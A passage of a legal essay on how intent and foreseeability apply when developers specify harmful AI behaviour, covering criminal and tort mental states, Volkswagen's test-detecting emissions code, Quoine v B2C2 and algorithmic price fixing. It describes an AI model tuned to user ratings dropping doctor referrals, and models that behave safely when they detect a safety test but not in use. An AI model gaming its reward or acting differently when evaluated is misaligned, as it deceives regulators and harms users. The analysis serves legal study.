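# Intent and foreseeability when developers specified an AI system's harmful behavior in advance

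## How the law grades intent, and how behavior gets into an AI system

Developers choose part of what an AI system does before anyone uses it. They write code, rules, training examples and scoring schemes, which the finished system follows more or less closely. It also does things that nobody wrote down. When a system injures someone, the outcome in court often depends on what the people behind it wanted, knew or should have anticipated. This is true in criminal law and in tort law, where an injured person sues for money. So it can matter whether a developer described the harmful behavior in advance.

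Suppose two companies each offer a chatbot that gives health advice. The first instructs its chatbot to answer questions about fasting in full and not to suggest seeing a doctor. The second gives no such instruction but trains its chatbot on users' ratings. Users give higher ratings to answers that don't mention a doctor, so the chatbot learns not to mention one. A diabetic user of each chatbot follows its advice and ends up in hospital. The two answers may be identical. The first company plainly meant its chatbot to answer that way, while the second can reply that it never chose the behavior. The strength of that reply depends on a few distinctions that people often miss when they talk about "intent".

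### The ladder of mental states

American criminal law mostly sorts mental states into four categories from the Model Penal Code, a template statute issued in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Code is not itself law, but legislatures borrow from it. The New Jersey statute in Justia's *2020 New Jersey Revised Statutes* uses the same four categories in nearly the same words. Antill's *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* calls the scheme dominant in American criminal law. The definitions here follow UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, a reprint of selected provisions. The last column applies them to the person who wrote the fasting instruction.

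| Mental state | Attitude to the harmful result | The author of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Wants users to fall ill |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Has no wish for illness but is sure it will follow |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Read a staff doctor's warning and released the chatbot anyway |
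| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | Never thought about diabetics |

For the two lower states, the Code also requires a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would act, so ordinary carelessness is not a crime under it. Proof of a higher state satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a criminal statute names no mental state, recklessness is enough, so recklessness is the threshold for many offenses.

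Tort law defines intent more broadly than the Model Penal Code, where "intentionally" means only "purposely". Tort lawyers mostly work from the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of state case law, which courts follow when they find them persuasive. Under Section 1 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, reprinted in a casebook from the legal-education publisher CALI, a person intends a consequence if they act with the purpose of producing it or act knowing that it is "substantially certain to result". A developer who regrets the injuries but is certain they will occur therefore intends them in a tort suit, but only knows of them in a prosecution under the Code.

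Below intent, recklessness in tort law is much like criminal recklessness, which is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Civil negligence requires less than criminal negligence. It is the failure to take the care a reasonable person would take against a foreseeable risk, even if the failure is not a gross deviation from that care. The standard is objective. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that a court would expect both an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert to know what a reasonably prudent AI modeler knows, and a developer could not plead ignorance of a common technique. The court would not expect either of them to have adopted last month's research.

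Courts cannot observe mental states directly, so they infer them. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay cite *Morissette v. United States*, a case about a man who took government property, in which the Supreme Court treated criminal intent as a basic requirement but still expected juries to infer it from circumstances. They also note that courts convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' mental states to them. A written instruction is unusual evidence because it records a choice directly, in the chooser's own words. But that choice is usually about how the system should behave, not about the injury at issue in the lawsuit.

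### Intending the answer and intending the injury

The Code makes this distinction by defining each mental state separately for the nature of a person's conduct and for its results. Strictly, the developer's conduct is writing the instruction and releasing the chatbot. The chatbot's answer is a first result, and the user's hospital stay is a second. The fasting instruction proves the developer's purpose as to the answer but almost nothing about the developer's mental state as to the hospital stay, since a person can write "do not suggest seeing a doctor" just to keep answers short.

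Under § 2.02(6) of the Code, a conditional purpose still counts as purpose unless the condition removes the harm the offense is meant to prevent. Behavior specifications (documents stating how a model should act) consist largely of conditional rules for responding if a user asks about something. A developer therefore can't defend itself at the first stage by arguing that it intended a particular answer only if someone asked. A developer that writes "Give the full fasting plan if the user asks" has a purpose to give the plan, though "Give it only if the user's doctor is supervising the fast" might fall within the exception.

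The CALI casebook stresses that most intentional torts do not require intent to cause the harm that actually happened. Someone who intends an unlawful contact is liable for a resulting bruise even if they did not intend to cause it. A chatbot, however, touches nobody, and its direct effects are on what people believe and feel. Under the Restatement, as quoted in Bublick (2009), proof of intent to cause physical harm gives a plaintiff a basic case for liability, but courts may add requirements when the intended harm is emotional or economic.

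For some instructions, the distinction nearly disappears. If a developer tells a chatbot to lie to customers about refunds, the false statement is most of the wrong, and the instruction proves intent to make it. A specification proves less when the output is a smaller part of the legal wrong. With bodily injury, some further fact has to connect the specification to the injury.

### What foreseeability does

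For most plaintiffs, that connecting fact is foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated this kind of harm. Lawyers use the word for three separate questions, which Zipursky (2009) distinguishes in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, using the Restatement (Third) as a guide.

Breach is the question whether the defendant was careless. Section 3 of the Restatement lists three main factors: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions. This is a verbal form of a test that Judge Learned Hand wrote as algebra in a 1947 case about a barge. A defendant is negligent if

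B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. The word "foreseeable" sets the point of view. P and L are the values a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand, and hindsight does not count. Nor does it matter that this particular defendant never made the estimate.

The judge decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff any duty of care at all. Courts have often ended cases early by declaring an injury unforeseeable and so finding no duty. The Restatement's drafters disapprove of that practice because they think it takes a question about carelessness away from the jury. Owen (2009), in *Figuring Foreseeability*, objects that in trying to stop the abuse they also discard a useful way to screen cases. The dispute matters for AI because free chatbots reach enormous numbers of people, and Choi expects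 that some courts might find no duty toward distant victims whom the developer could not have had in mind at release.

The next requirement is scope of liability, which older cases call proximate cause. A defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In the standard illustration, given in Zipursky, a father hands his child a loaded gun, and the child drops it on someone's foot and breaks a toe. Giving a child a loaded gun is negligent because the gun may go off. An unloaded gun could have broken the toe just as easily, so the father is not liable for the injury, even though anyone can foresee a child dropping something heavy. Steenson (2023) states the test as whether the harm was of the same general type that made the conduct tortious.

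The "general type" standard works against the second chatbot company. The company could not have predicted the exact sentence its chatbot produced or who would read it, but Owen requires only that it could have foreseen that kind of harm, from that kind of hazard, to that kind of person. Choi applies the same idea to models whose behavior is truly unpredictable and finds that the unpredictability gives developers little excuse. The developer released a volatile system without proper controls, and the precise manner of injury is unimportant if the developer should have foreseen its general nature. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. Neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted the hacking, but it was arguably foreseeable to the developer,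 who may be liable for not guarding against it.

A weakness of the foreseeability test is that its result depends on how specifically the harm is described. "A health chatbot gives someone dangerous advice" and "A chatbot trained on ratings stops mentioning doctors to people who take insulin" describe the same event, but the first is highly foreseeable and the second much less so. *Foreseeability Conventions* reports that critics have complained for more than a century that a decision-maker can characterize almost any consequence as foreseeable or unforeseeable. The cases in Owen partly support the critics. A Maryland court held it unforeseeable as a matter of law that children would play with a gasoline can that had no childproof cap, where the label warned against keeping the can in living areas. A Wisconsin court had found much the same danger foreseeable. After the 1993 bombing of the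 World Trade Center, a federal appeals court ruled that fertilizer makers could not reasonably have foreseen that use of their product. After the 2001 attacks, another federal court ruled that an aircraft maker might have foreseen a hijacking through an insecure cockpit door.

A written specification reduces this freedom. If the developer's own document mentions the danger, even to dismiss it, the argument over how to describe the harm is already partly settled.

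Foreseeability also governs whether an intervening act, meaning a later act by the victim or a third party, breaks the legal chain between the defendant's conduct and the harm. A foreseeable act generally does not. Choi thinks a developer has a better argument that the chain is broken when someone else has retrained the model and substantially changed its behavior, and a poor one when it argues that the model itself was the intervening actor.

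### Products, warnings and punishment

Many plaintiffs sue for product liability as well as negligence. A design defect is a fault in the plan, present in every unit made as intended, while a manufacturing defect is a departure from the plan. In many states, a plaintiff claiming a design defect has to show a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. When the design is a sentence of instructions, the plaintiff can easily propose an alternative by deleting the sentence or adding another. Failure to warn means leaving out instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Neither claim requires proof that anyone wanted or expected an injury.

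Whether an AI system is a "product" is less settled. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues reported that the most common answer was that software is not a product unless it comes inside a physical object. Gervais and Nay describe courts moving away from that position, and their main example is a 2025 federal ruling in Florida against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

Mental states matter again for punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish malice, fraud or conscious disregard of safety. What a developer knew can therefore greatly affect how much it owes, even after it has lost on negligence or defect.

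### Five hundred expected injuries

Suppose the fasting instruction causes a serious injury once in every 100,000 conversations, and the chatbot holds 50 million conversations a year.

50,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 500

The company should expect about 500 serious injuries. If the conversations are independent, the yearly count has about a 95% chance of falling between roughly 455 and 545. The chance of a year with no injuries is about e^−500, which is effectively zero. If the company has done this calculation, does it know that it will injure people?

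The company obviously knows, in the ordinary sense of the word. Under a literal reading of § 1 of the Restatement, someone who acts knowing that a consequence is substantially certain intends that consequence, so the company would be an intentional wrongdoer 500 times over.

The Restatement rejects that reading. A comment to § 1 limits the substantial-certainty test to a defendant who is sure of harming a particular victim, or someone within a small class of potential victims in a localized area. Without a limit like this, every carmaker would count as intending road deaths, and every contractor who builds enough tall buildings to predict how many workers will fall would count as intending those falls.

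In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the tort and criminal law scholar Kenneth Simons distinguishes individualized knowledge from statistical knowledge, which is knowing that an activity will almost certainly hurt someone because of its scale, without knowing whom. A driver who keeps going when certain of hitting the pedestrian ahead does something close to murder, but a firm that begins a huge construction project may be doing nothing wrong, even if it is just as certain that someone will die on it. Certainty is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Much of Simons's explanation is that many individually acceptable risks do not add up to a knowing injury merely because one actor takes them all.

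It can seem perverse that a company sure to injure one of ten people in a room intends the injury, while a company sure to injure 500 strangers does not. The best reply is that each person in the room faces a one-in-ten chance of injury, while each conversation with the chatbot carries a chance of one in 100,000, and people routinely impose risks that small on each other. But this reply only works if the small risk was acceptable to begin with, which the arithmetic doesn't show. Simons's argument protects the contractor because tall buildings are useful and somebody has taken reasonable care on the site. An instruction to leave out the doctor merits the same protection only if it is also useful and the company took reasonable care.

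So the company is less culpable for the 500 injuries, but not blameless. If the average injury costs $200,000, the expected loss in Hand's formula is $100 million a year, or $2 a conversation. The precaution is one added sentence about seeing a doctor, which takes an afternoon to write. After that, the only burden is whatever users lose by reading a slightly longer answer. Unless that loss exceeds $2 a conversation, keeping the instruction is negligent. More conversations make the company's position worse, because they increase the expected loss without adding to the work of writing the sentence.

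Recklessness is harder to judge. A company that has calculated the risk is aware of it, so the "consciously" requirement is met. Whether the risk is "substantial" depends on the unit of measurement. It looks trivial per conversation, which is the measure a defense lawyer would choose, and enormous per year, which is the one a prosecutor would choose. The Code tells the factfinder to consider the purpose of the conduct, so a risk taken for very little should count for more than the same risk taken to build a hospital.

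The company can also learn over time which users are in danger. Suppose its logs show that nearly all the injuries fall on 300 users who have mentioned taking insulin. The company can now list the people at risk, and it begins to resemble the defendant with a small class of potential victims, although "localized area" has no obvious meaning for a website. It makes no difference that the author of the instruction knew none of this when writing it, because keeping the instruction in use is also conduct, and that conduct is ongoing.

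### How behavior gets into a model

All of this assumes that the instruction caused the answer. That is obvious with an ordinary computer program, but with a language model, which produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, it depends on which of several methods the developer used.

Code determines the output most tightly. If a programmer writes that any message containing the word "insulin" triggers a warning, the warning appears every time, bugs aside, and the programmer can know this from reading the line.

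A system prompt is standing text that a deployed model receives before the user's message. The fasting instruction would probably be part of it. A system prompt takes effect at once, and a developer can rewrite it in a minute or use a different one for each customer. Models follow system prompts most of the time, but they can drift from them in a long conversation, and a determined user can sometimes get a model to ignore them.

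A behavior specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, affects the output less directly. It influences the model only if the developer trains the model on its text, uses it to write example answers, or uses it to guide the people or other models that grade answers during training. A developer can therefore write a rule sincerely and the model may still not learn it. The model might also have behaved as the rule describes without it. A plaintiff who quotes a rule has to expect both arguments, because negligence requires that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. The plaintiff can also rely on the developer's decision to release the model, and as Choi observes, the mere use of an AI system will often be enough to prove but-for causation.

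Training data shapes a model's behavior by example. When a developer pays doctors to write a thousand sample answers about fasting, those answers are close to a specification. A developer that trains on billions of web pages has chosen the source but cannot have read all the pages. Either way, the model picks up patterns and extends them to questions no example covered.

Reward design is the choice of what to score during reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model tries many outputs and high-scoring ones become more frequent. The reward defines what counts as success but not how to achieve it. The second company chose users' ratings as the score, and leaving out the doctor turned out to be one way to score well.

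Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, add the design choices made around the model: how long its memory lasts, how far ahead it plans, and which tools it may use without approval. None of these choices describes a harmful act, but together they determine how much freedom the system has to arrive at one through a chain of steps that, in their account, no single human specifies or anticipates. They propose scoring each system from 0 to 4 on five traits, including purpose and foresight, and averaging the scores to decide how much oversight it needs. They acknowledge that the index is untested. It measures how purposefully the system behaves, so a court would still have to consider the developer's state of mind separately.

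Unspecified behavior is behavior that arises from training or from pursuing a task and that no one described or chose. It is common. Gervais and Nay cite the remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that generative AI systems are grown more than they are built, and add that these systems form plans and intermediate goals that nobody set out in advance. Outside plain code, most behavior falls somewhere between fully specified and fully unspecified, depending on how precisely the developer described it and how reliably the channel delivers it.

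What the developer found out before release matters as much as either. Suppose a tester at the second company reports, a week before launch, that the chatbot never mentions doctors to people who are fasting, and the company launches on schedule. Although nobody there wrote the rule, the company would have known almost exactly what the first company knew about its chatbot's answers.

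## Volkswagen's emissions software

From 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States, including Audis and Porsches, with software that kept pollution low in laboratory tests but let it rise on the road. Engineers wrote this behavior in ordinary code, without machine learning, and their managers knew what it did, so nobody at Volkswagen could argue, as the second chatbot company could, that it had emerged from training. The code helped prove several crimes, but not the crime of injuring people.

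### How the code recognized a test

American regulators test how much nitrogen oxide (NOx), a group of gases that harm the lungs, a car emits. They run the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car follows a schedule of speeds that any carmaker can look up. The main schedule lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles.

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out the method from the firmware and technical documents of the engine control unit, the computer that manages fuel and exhaust. The program kept its result in one variable, with 1 for a test and 0 for normal driving. A version from 2009 worked like this:

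1. When the engine started, the program checked that the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140 °C and that air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at 2,000 meters. Almost any start passes, so almost every trip began in test mode.
2. As the car moved, the program tracked the time *t* since the car had first passed a set speed, and the distance *d* it had covered. It held seven pairs of curves, each pair giving the lowest and highest distance that would fit a test profile at each moment.
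3. For each profile *i*, it checked whether L<sub>i</sub>(t) ≤ d ≤ U<sub>i</sub>(t). Once the car strayed outside those limits, the program crossed out profile *i* for the rest of the trip.
4. When it had crossed out all seven, it set the variable to 0.

Some simpler conditions, such as too many engine revolutions, could also end test mode. Later versions had ten profiles. The three new ones fitted the test schedules more loosely, so engineers added a steering check. Drivers don't steer on a dynamometer, so turning the wheel more than 20° from straight for a second ruled the profile out.

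The variable then selected one of two groups of engine settings. Contag and colleagues found that it affected fuel injection and exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds exhaust back into the engine. Recirculation lowers NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. In the larger 3-liter engines, Audi's software injected less of the urea solution that breaks down NOx. This allowed a smaller urea tank, a bigger trunk and longer intervals between services.

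The more closely such code fits the test, the more it proves by itself. Volkswagen's code used a curve that follows the American test schedule for half an hour. Quieting an engine doesn't require such a curve, although that is what the variable's name in the technical documents, "customer-specific acoustic condition", sounds like it is for. In a Fiat 500X, Contag and colleagues found only a timer, which made one kind of exhaust cleaning less frequent 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. A timer leaves more room for an innocent explanation, and Fiat Chrysler had publicly denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test. The labels in Fiat's case were harder to explain innocently, because the documents called the two sets of rules "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving".

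### The numbers on the road

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) revealed the gap in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* by driving three diesels around California with measuring equipment on board. They did not name the cars, but slides from West Virginia University (2019) identify them as a VW Jetta, a VW Passat and a BMW X5. The legal limit was about 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometer.

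| Car | In the laboratory (g/km) | On the road, as a multiple of the limit | On the road (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 0.022 | 15 to 35 | about 0.65 to 1.5 |
| Passat | 0.016 | 5 to 20 | about 0.22 to 0.86 |

At its worst, the Jetta emitted nearly 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The BMW met the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold in the hills, so a bad road result does not prove cheating. Thompson and colleagues drew no conclusion about anyone's motives. Volkswagen took another sixteen months to admit what the software did.

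### From the function to the people who approved it

A curve fitted to a test schedule shows that somebody meant to beat the test, but prosecutors still had to show who. The Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen includes a statement of facts that the company accepted as true. The statement describes the conduct of six managers, identified as Supervisor A to Supervisor F, all below the company's top board.

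In May 2006 an engineer emailed colleagues about the software, whose concept Volkswagen was borrowing from Audi. The engineer called it pure cycle-beating and warned them not to use it in that form for the American project. That autumn, engineers took their objections to Supervisor B. After a briefing on the software's purpose, Supervisor B decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. Supervisor C also approved the software after a contentious meeting in October 2007, knowing that the cars could not pass emissions tests without it.

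In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained the problem to Supervisors A and E using a document, which each supervisor told them to destroy. The engineers' remedy was to start the car in road mode, switch to test mode only when the software recognized a test, and add the steering check. Supervisor A approved the check in April 2013. That approval is among the most damaging evidence against Volkswagen because it rules out the defense that old code had survived by oversight. Volkswagen also installed the change in cars that customers brought in for maintenance, and told them it was an improvement.

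After the road results came out in 2014, a task force gave Supervisor E a presentation that included the possible fines per car. In August 2015, Supervisors A and D approved a script for concealing the software from California regulators at a meeting the next day. One employee disobeyed and told the regulators that the cars ran differently on the rollers than on the road. About 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

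In its announcement of charges against individuals, as quoted by Automotive Fleet, the Justice Department named Jens Hadler as the manager who presided over a meeting about disagreements on the project and said Richard Dorenkamp attended. These were accusations, and Volkswagen's own admissions do not settle an individual manager's guilt. Much of the evidence of what managers knew exists because subordinates objected, since an engineer who asks a supervisor for a decision creates a record that the supervisor understood the question.

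### What the crimes were

According to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* (2017), Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies on March 10, 2017. The conspiracy count had several objects, each with its own mental element.

| Offense | What had to be deliberate |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Knowingly joining an agreement to obstruct the Environmental Protection Agency by dishonest means |
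| Conspiracy to commit wire fraud | Joining a scheme to get money or property by deception, with intent to defraud |
| Conspiracy to violate the Clean Air Act | Joining an agreement to put false statements, known to be false, in required documents |
| Obstruction of justice | Destroying records in order to keep them out of an official proceeding |
| Importing goods by false statement | Making a statement known to be false to get the cars into the country |

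None of these offenses has injury as an element. Volkswagen lied about meeting the emissions limits, and the code was strong evidence that the people responsible for the lie knew the cars did not meet them. Prosecutors did not have to show that a manager wanted anyone to breathe more NOx or knew that anyone would fall ill.

Proving intent to injure would have been much harder. The extra nitrogen oxides from 585,000 cars very probably made some people ill, but this is known only statistically, and no doctor can identify a particular patient whose asthma attack the emissions caused. Prosecutors did charge Ford over deaths in the Pinto case, but in that case the victims were known.

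The penalty also followed the deception. The plea agreement describes the victims as people who bought the cars. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, prosecutors started from a loss of $8.54 billion, which they had already halved to allow for the uncertainty of a trial. Multipliers for culpability produced a range of about $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion. They took about 20 percent off the bottom figure and credited Volkswagen with the $11 billion it was paying to car owners and into a fund for reducing NOx pollution:

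17.1 × 0.8 − 11 ≈ 2.7

The agreed criminal fine was $2.8 billion. Volkswagen also paid $1.5 billion in civil penalties and accepted three years' probation under an outside monitor.

Two employees went to prison in the United States. James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and cooperated with prosecutors. In August 2017 the judge sentenced him to 40 months and a $200,000 fine. Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, misled regulators in 2015, long after others had designed the code. He received seven years and a $400,000 fine that December. Liang's cooperation explains some of the difference, but Schmidt's longer sentence also makes sense if the crime was lying about the software.

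### How a company comes to have a guilty mind

Federal law attributes an employee's mental state to a company if the employee, however junior, acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The rule dates from *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). Volkswagen admitted that its employees met both conditions. Those who deleted files did so to protect both the company and themselves, and that mixed motive is enough. The Model Penal Code is narrower, and for many offenses it requires that the board or a high-ranking manager authorized or recklessly tolerated the crime. Supervisor A, who oversaw about 10,000 people, might well have met that standard too.

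This rule works when one person knows enough to be guilty, but in a large company that knowledge may be split among several employees. Suppose a tester at the fasting chatbot's developer knows that the chatbot never mentions doctors, a support clerk knows that diabetic users have been hospitalized, and the two have never spoken. Under the "collective knowledge" theory, the company counts as knowing both facts even though no employee does.

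The leading case on collective corporate knowledge is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller checks at once, and the bank failed to file the reports that federal law required. The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge, and the appeals court approved. The appeals court also cited evidence of the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties, so skeptics read the decision as being about deliberate ignorance. In 2010 another federal appeals court rejected a similar instruction in a civil false-claims suit against Science Applications International Corporation, objecting that it could make a company liable for knowingly false claims when no single employee knew they were false.

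Courts can combine what several employees knew to find that a company had knowledge, but they have been much less willing to combine several people's innocent states of mind into an intent to defraud. Prosecutors did not need to try this with Volkswagen, because its supervisors each knew about the software, the test and the lie.

Under German law, only human beings can commit crimes, so a company pays an administrative fine when a manager commits an offense or fails to supervise. In 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig, near Volkswagen's headquarters, fined the company €1 billion for negligent supervision, whereas the case in Detroit treated its conduct as deliberate fraud. The fine consisted of a €5 million penalty, the maximum for negligence, and €995 million to take away the company's gains.

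Individuals in Germany do face prosecution for fraud, and the threshold for intent there is lower than the Model Penal Code's threshold for knowledge. A person who sees that a deception may occur and accepts it can have the necessary intent, although fraud also requires that the person aim to enrich someone. In May 2025, after a trial of nearly four years, the Braunschweig court convicted four former managers of fraud. Two received prison terms, one of four and a half years and the other of two years and seven months, and two received suspended sentences. Knauth (2026) reports in *Prozess (Gericht): Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* that an appeal was still pending in late November 2026 and the judgment was not final.

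The last of the major trials opened that month against six other former managers and employees. Prosecutors accuse them, among other things, of knowing about the illegal software and failing in their duty to stop the production and sale of the more than nine million cars that had it. On that theory, a manager with a duty to act can be guilty for knowing about the software and letting sales continue, even without having helped write it.

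### What carries over to AI

A developer could write a defeat device in plain English by instructing a model, in its system prompt, to refuse dangerous requests when the conversation looks like a safety test and to answer them otherwise. If the company then gave the test results to a regulator as a fair picture of the model, the charges against Volkswagen would apply almost unchanged. Without a false statement to a regulator or a customer, the same prompt would not be fraud, even if it was reckless.

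The fasting instruction would be harder to prosecute, because it proves intent to give the answer but not to cause the injury. It would still be strong evidence of fraud if the company had advertised that its chatbot refers risky cases to a doctor. Who wrote the instruction may also be disputed, as it could have been with the engine code. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that the supplier, Bosch, created the function and that Volkswagen switched it on. An AI company and the business that configures its model divide the work similarly, which can raise questions of accomplice liability, as in Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI.

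A company can commit fraud even if no one programmed the behavior it conceals. Suppose training alone produces a model that behaves better when tested than in use, and an engineer notices before the company files its test results. If the person who signs the filing also knows this, and knows that the results are misleading, the filing is as much a lie as Volkswagen's was. If only the engineer knows, and has never heard of the filing, prosecutors would have to rely on the employees' collective knowledge. That might establish that the company knew the facts, but probably not that it intended to deceive anyone.

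## Trading and pricing programs: whose knowledge counts when code acts

Volkswagen's supervisors knew what their software was doing as it ran, but trading programs usually run with nobody watching, so a program can make a contract before anyone knows it exists. If the other party later argues that the deal was an obvious mistake, a court has to decide whose knowledge matters, and at what moment. The leading decision is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). It is a contract case and involved no crime or bodily injury, but the judges had to identify a human state of mind for an act that only a computer had performed.

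### The fallback price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market maker, a trader that constantly offers both to buy and to sell so that others have someone to trade with. B2C2, a British company, was a much smaller market maker there. Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, had designed almost all of its trading program.

The program calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It could not run on an empty order book, so Boonen gave it a fallback price for selling ether. He first tried a very high number, then 50 bitcoin per ether, and settled on 10. The market price was about 0.04. In April 2017 the fallback came into use:

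1. On April 13 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own market-making program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, and it stopped placing new orders for ether.
2. Over the next six days the existing orders ran down.
3. On April 19 the exchange's software valued the positions of two customers who had borrowed ether. With so few orders left, it calculated that they might be unable to repay, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.
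4. B2C2's program, short of real orders, had switched to its fallback, and its offers were now the cheapest available.

The programs made 13 trades, in which B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market price, that ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although filled orders were irreversible under its own terms, and B2C2 sued.

### The programmer's state of mind

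Quoine's main defense was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release someone from a contract if they were wrong about a fundamental term. In Singapore, the contract is void if the other side actually knew of the mistake. If the other side should have known but didn't, a court may set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. By four votes to one, the judges held that when deterministic programs make a contract, the knowledge that counts is the programmer's. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so the majority worked backward from the output to the person who had fixed it. They asked whether Boonen had set the price with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken person would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit that mistake. (Constructive knowledge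 is what a reasonable person in his position would have known.)

The programmer's knowledge counts from the time the program is written until the contract is made. If a programmer writes innocent code but later learns that it is about to profit from someone's error, and leaves it running for that reason, having been innocent at the start does not protect the programmer. Knowing the type of error is enough, even if the programmer did not foresee the exact one.

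B2C2 won on the contract claim. Boonen had foreseen that the order book might empty and knew that his program would then offer ether at 10 bitcoin. But he thought a sale at that price unlikely, and he had never considered that the exchange might forcibly close customers' positions. The trial judge found that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and called the design opportunistic but not sinister. The appeal judges accepted those findings.

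The majority also had a simpler reason for rejecting part of the defense. The two customers were mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, which is not a term of a sale of ether. The majority then examined Boonen's knowledge on the assumption that the mistake did count, so a later court could treat some of that analysis as unnecessary to the result.

Boonen specified the price as exactly as anyone can specify a behavior. That proved he meant to offer ether at 10 bitcoin, but not that he knew a buyer at that price would be making a mistake. Similarly, a developer who wrote the fasting instruction intended the answer but did not necessarily intend the injury.

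### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, thought the majority had examined the wrong moment. A human trader who saw someone paying 250 times the market price would know at once that something had gone wrong. B2C2 did know at once, and at 6:15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently".

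Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. The only possible answer was that a major error had occurred, so he would have let Quoine undo the trades. He based this on equity, the more flexible branch of English-derived law, partly so that a court could refuse to undo a trade if an innocent third party had since bought the bitcoin.

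Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", also argued that hardly anyone could satisfy the majority's test. The programmer would have to predict the particular breakdown, or believe that every conceivable sale at the price must be a mistake. Boonen said he had wanted to cover very unusual or unfathomable market events, and a programmer with that vague possibility in mind would not believe that every such sale must be a mistake. The company would therefore keep a windfall that, in Mance's view, an honorable trader would expect to give back.

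The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade through programs and had not negotiated for a chance to review the deals. It found it artificial to imagine them meeting on a trading floor.

Mance's argument is stronger if the aim is to return money that was received by accident. His test is much less suitable for deciding blame, because it shows only that the deal was a mistake, not what anyone at B2C2 knew when the program made it. A criminal court could not convict Boonen based on what he realized the following morning.

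### When nobody wrote the response

The majority tied their rule to determinism because B2C2's program could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do and could not develop its own responses to new conditions. But a trained model can be deterministic without anyone having chosen its responses. If a developer turns off the random element in a language model's choice of words, the model will, at least in principle, give the same answer to the same question every time, which makes it deterministic in the court's sense even though nobody chose the answer. A programmer can also write a program that picks between two prices at random. That program is not deterministic, but its author knows both prices. The reason for looking into the programmer's mind is that the programmer chose the response, and repeatability is only a rough sign of that.

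The trial judge had left the harder case open, saying that the law would have to develop where a computer creates artificial intelligence and could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* identifies the remaining question of whose mental state counts when such a system makes a contract and no human takes part. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using the system's goal-directedness as evidence of human intent.

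Part of the majority's rule applies to learned systems without any new theory, because the judges counted the knowledge of the person running the program as well as its author's, up to the moment of the contract. If a company finds that its trained trading model makes much of its money from other people's typing errors, and keeps the model running to collect more, the company has the knowledge that Boonen lacked, even though no programmer wrote the strategy.

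### An agreement carried out in code

Price fixing shows the difference between written and learned behavior more clearly, because either can lead people and programs to the same high price.

David Topkins was a director at a California company that sold posters on Amazon Marketplace. The company and its rivals used commercial software that collected competitors' prices and applied the seller's pricing rules. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, *Information, United States of America v. David Topkins* (2015), Topkins and rival sellers discussed the prices of certain posters and agreed to fix them. The arrangement lasted from about September 2013 to January 2014. To carry it out, they agreed to adopt particular pricing algorithms that would coordinate their price changes, and Topkins wrote code that made his company's software follow the agreement.

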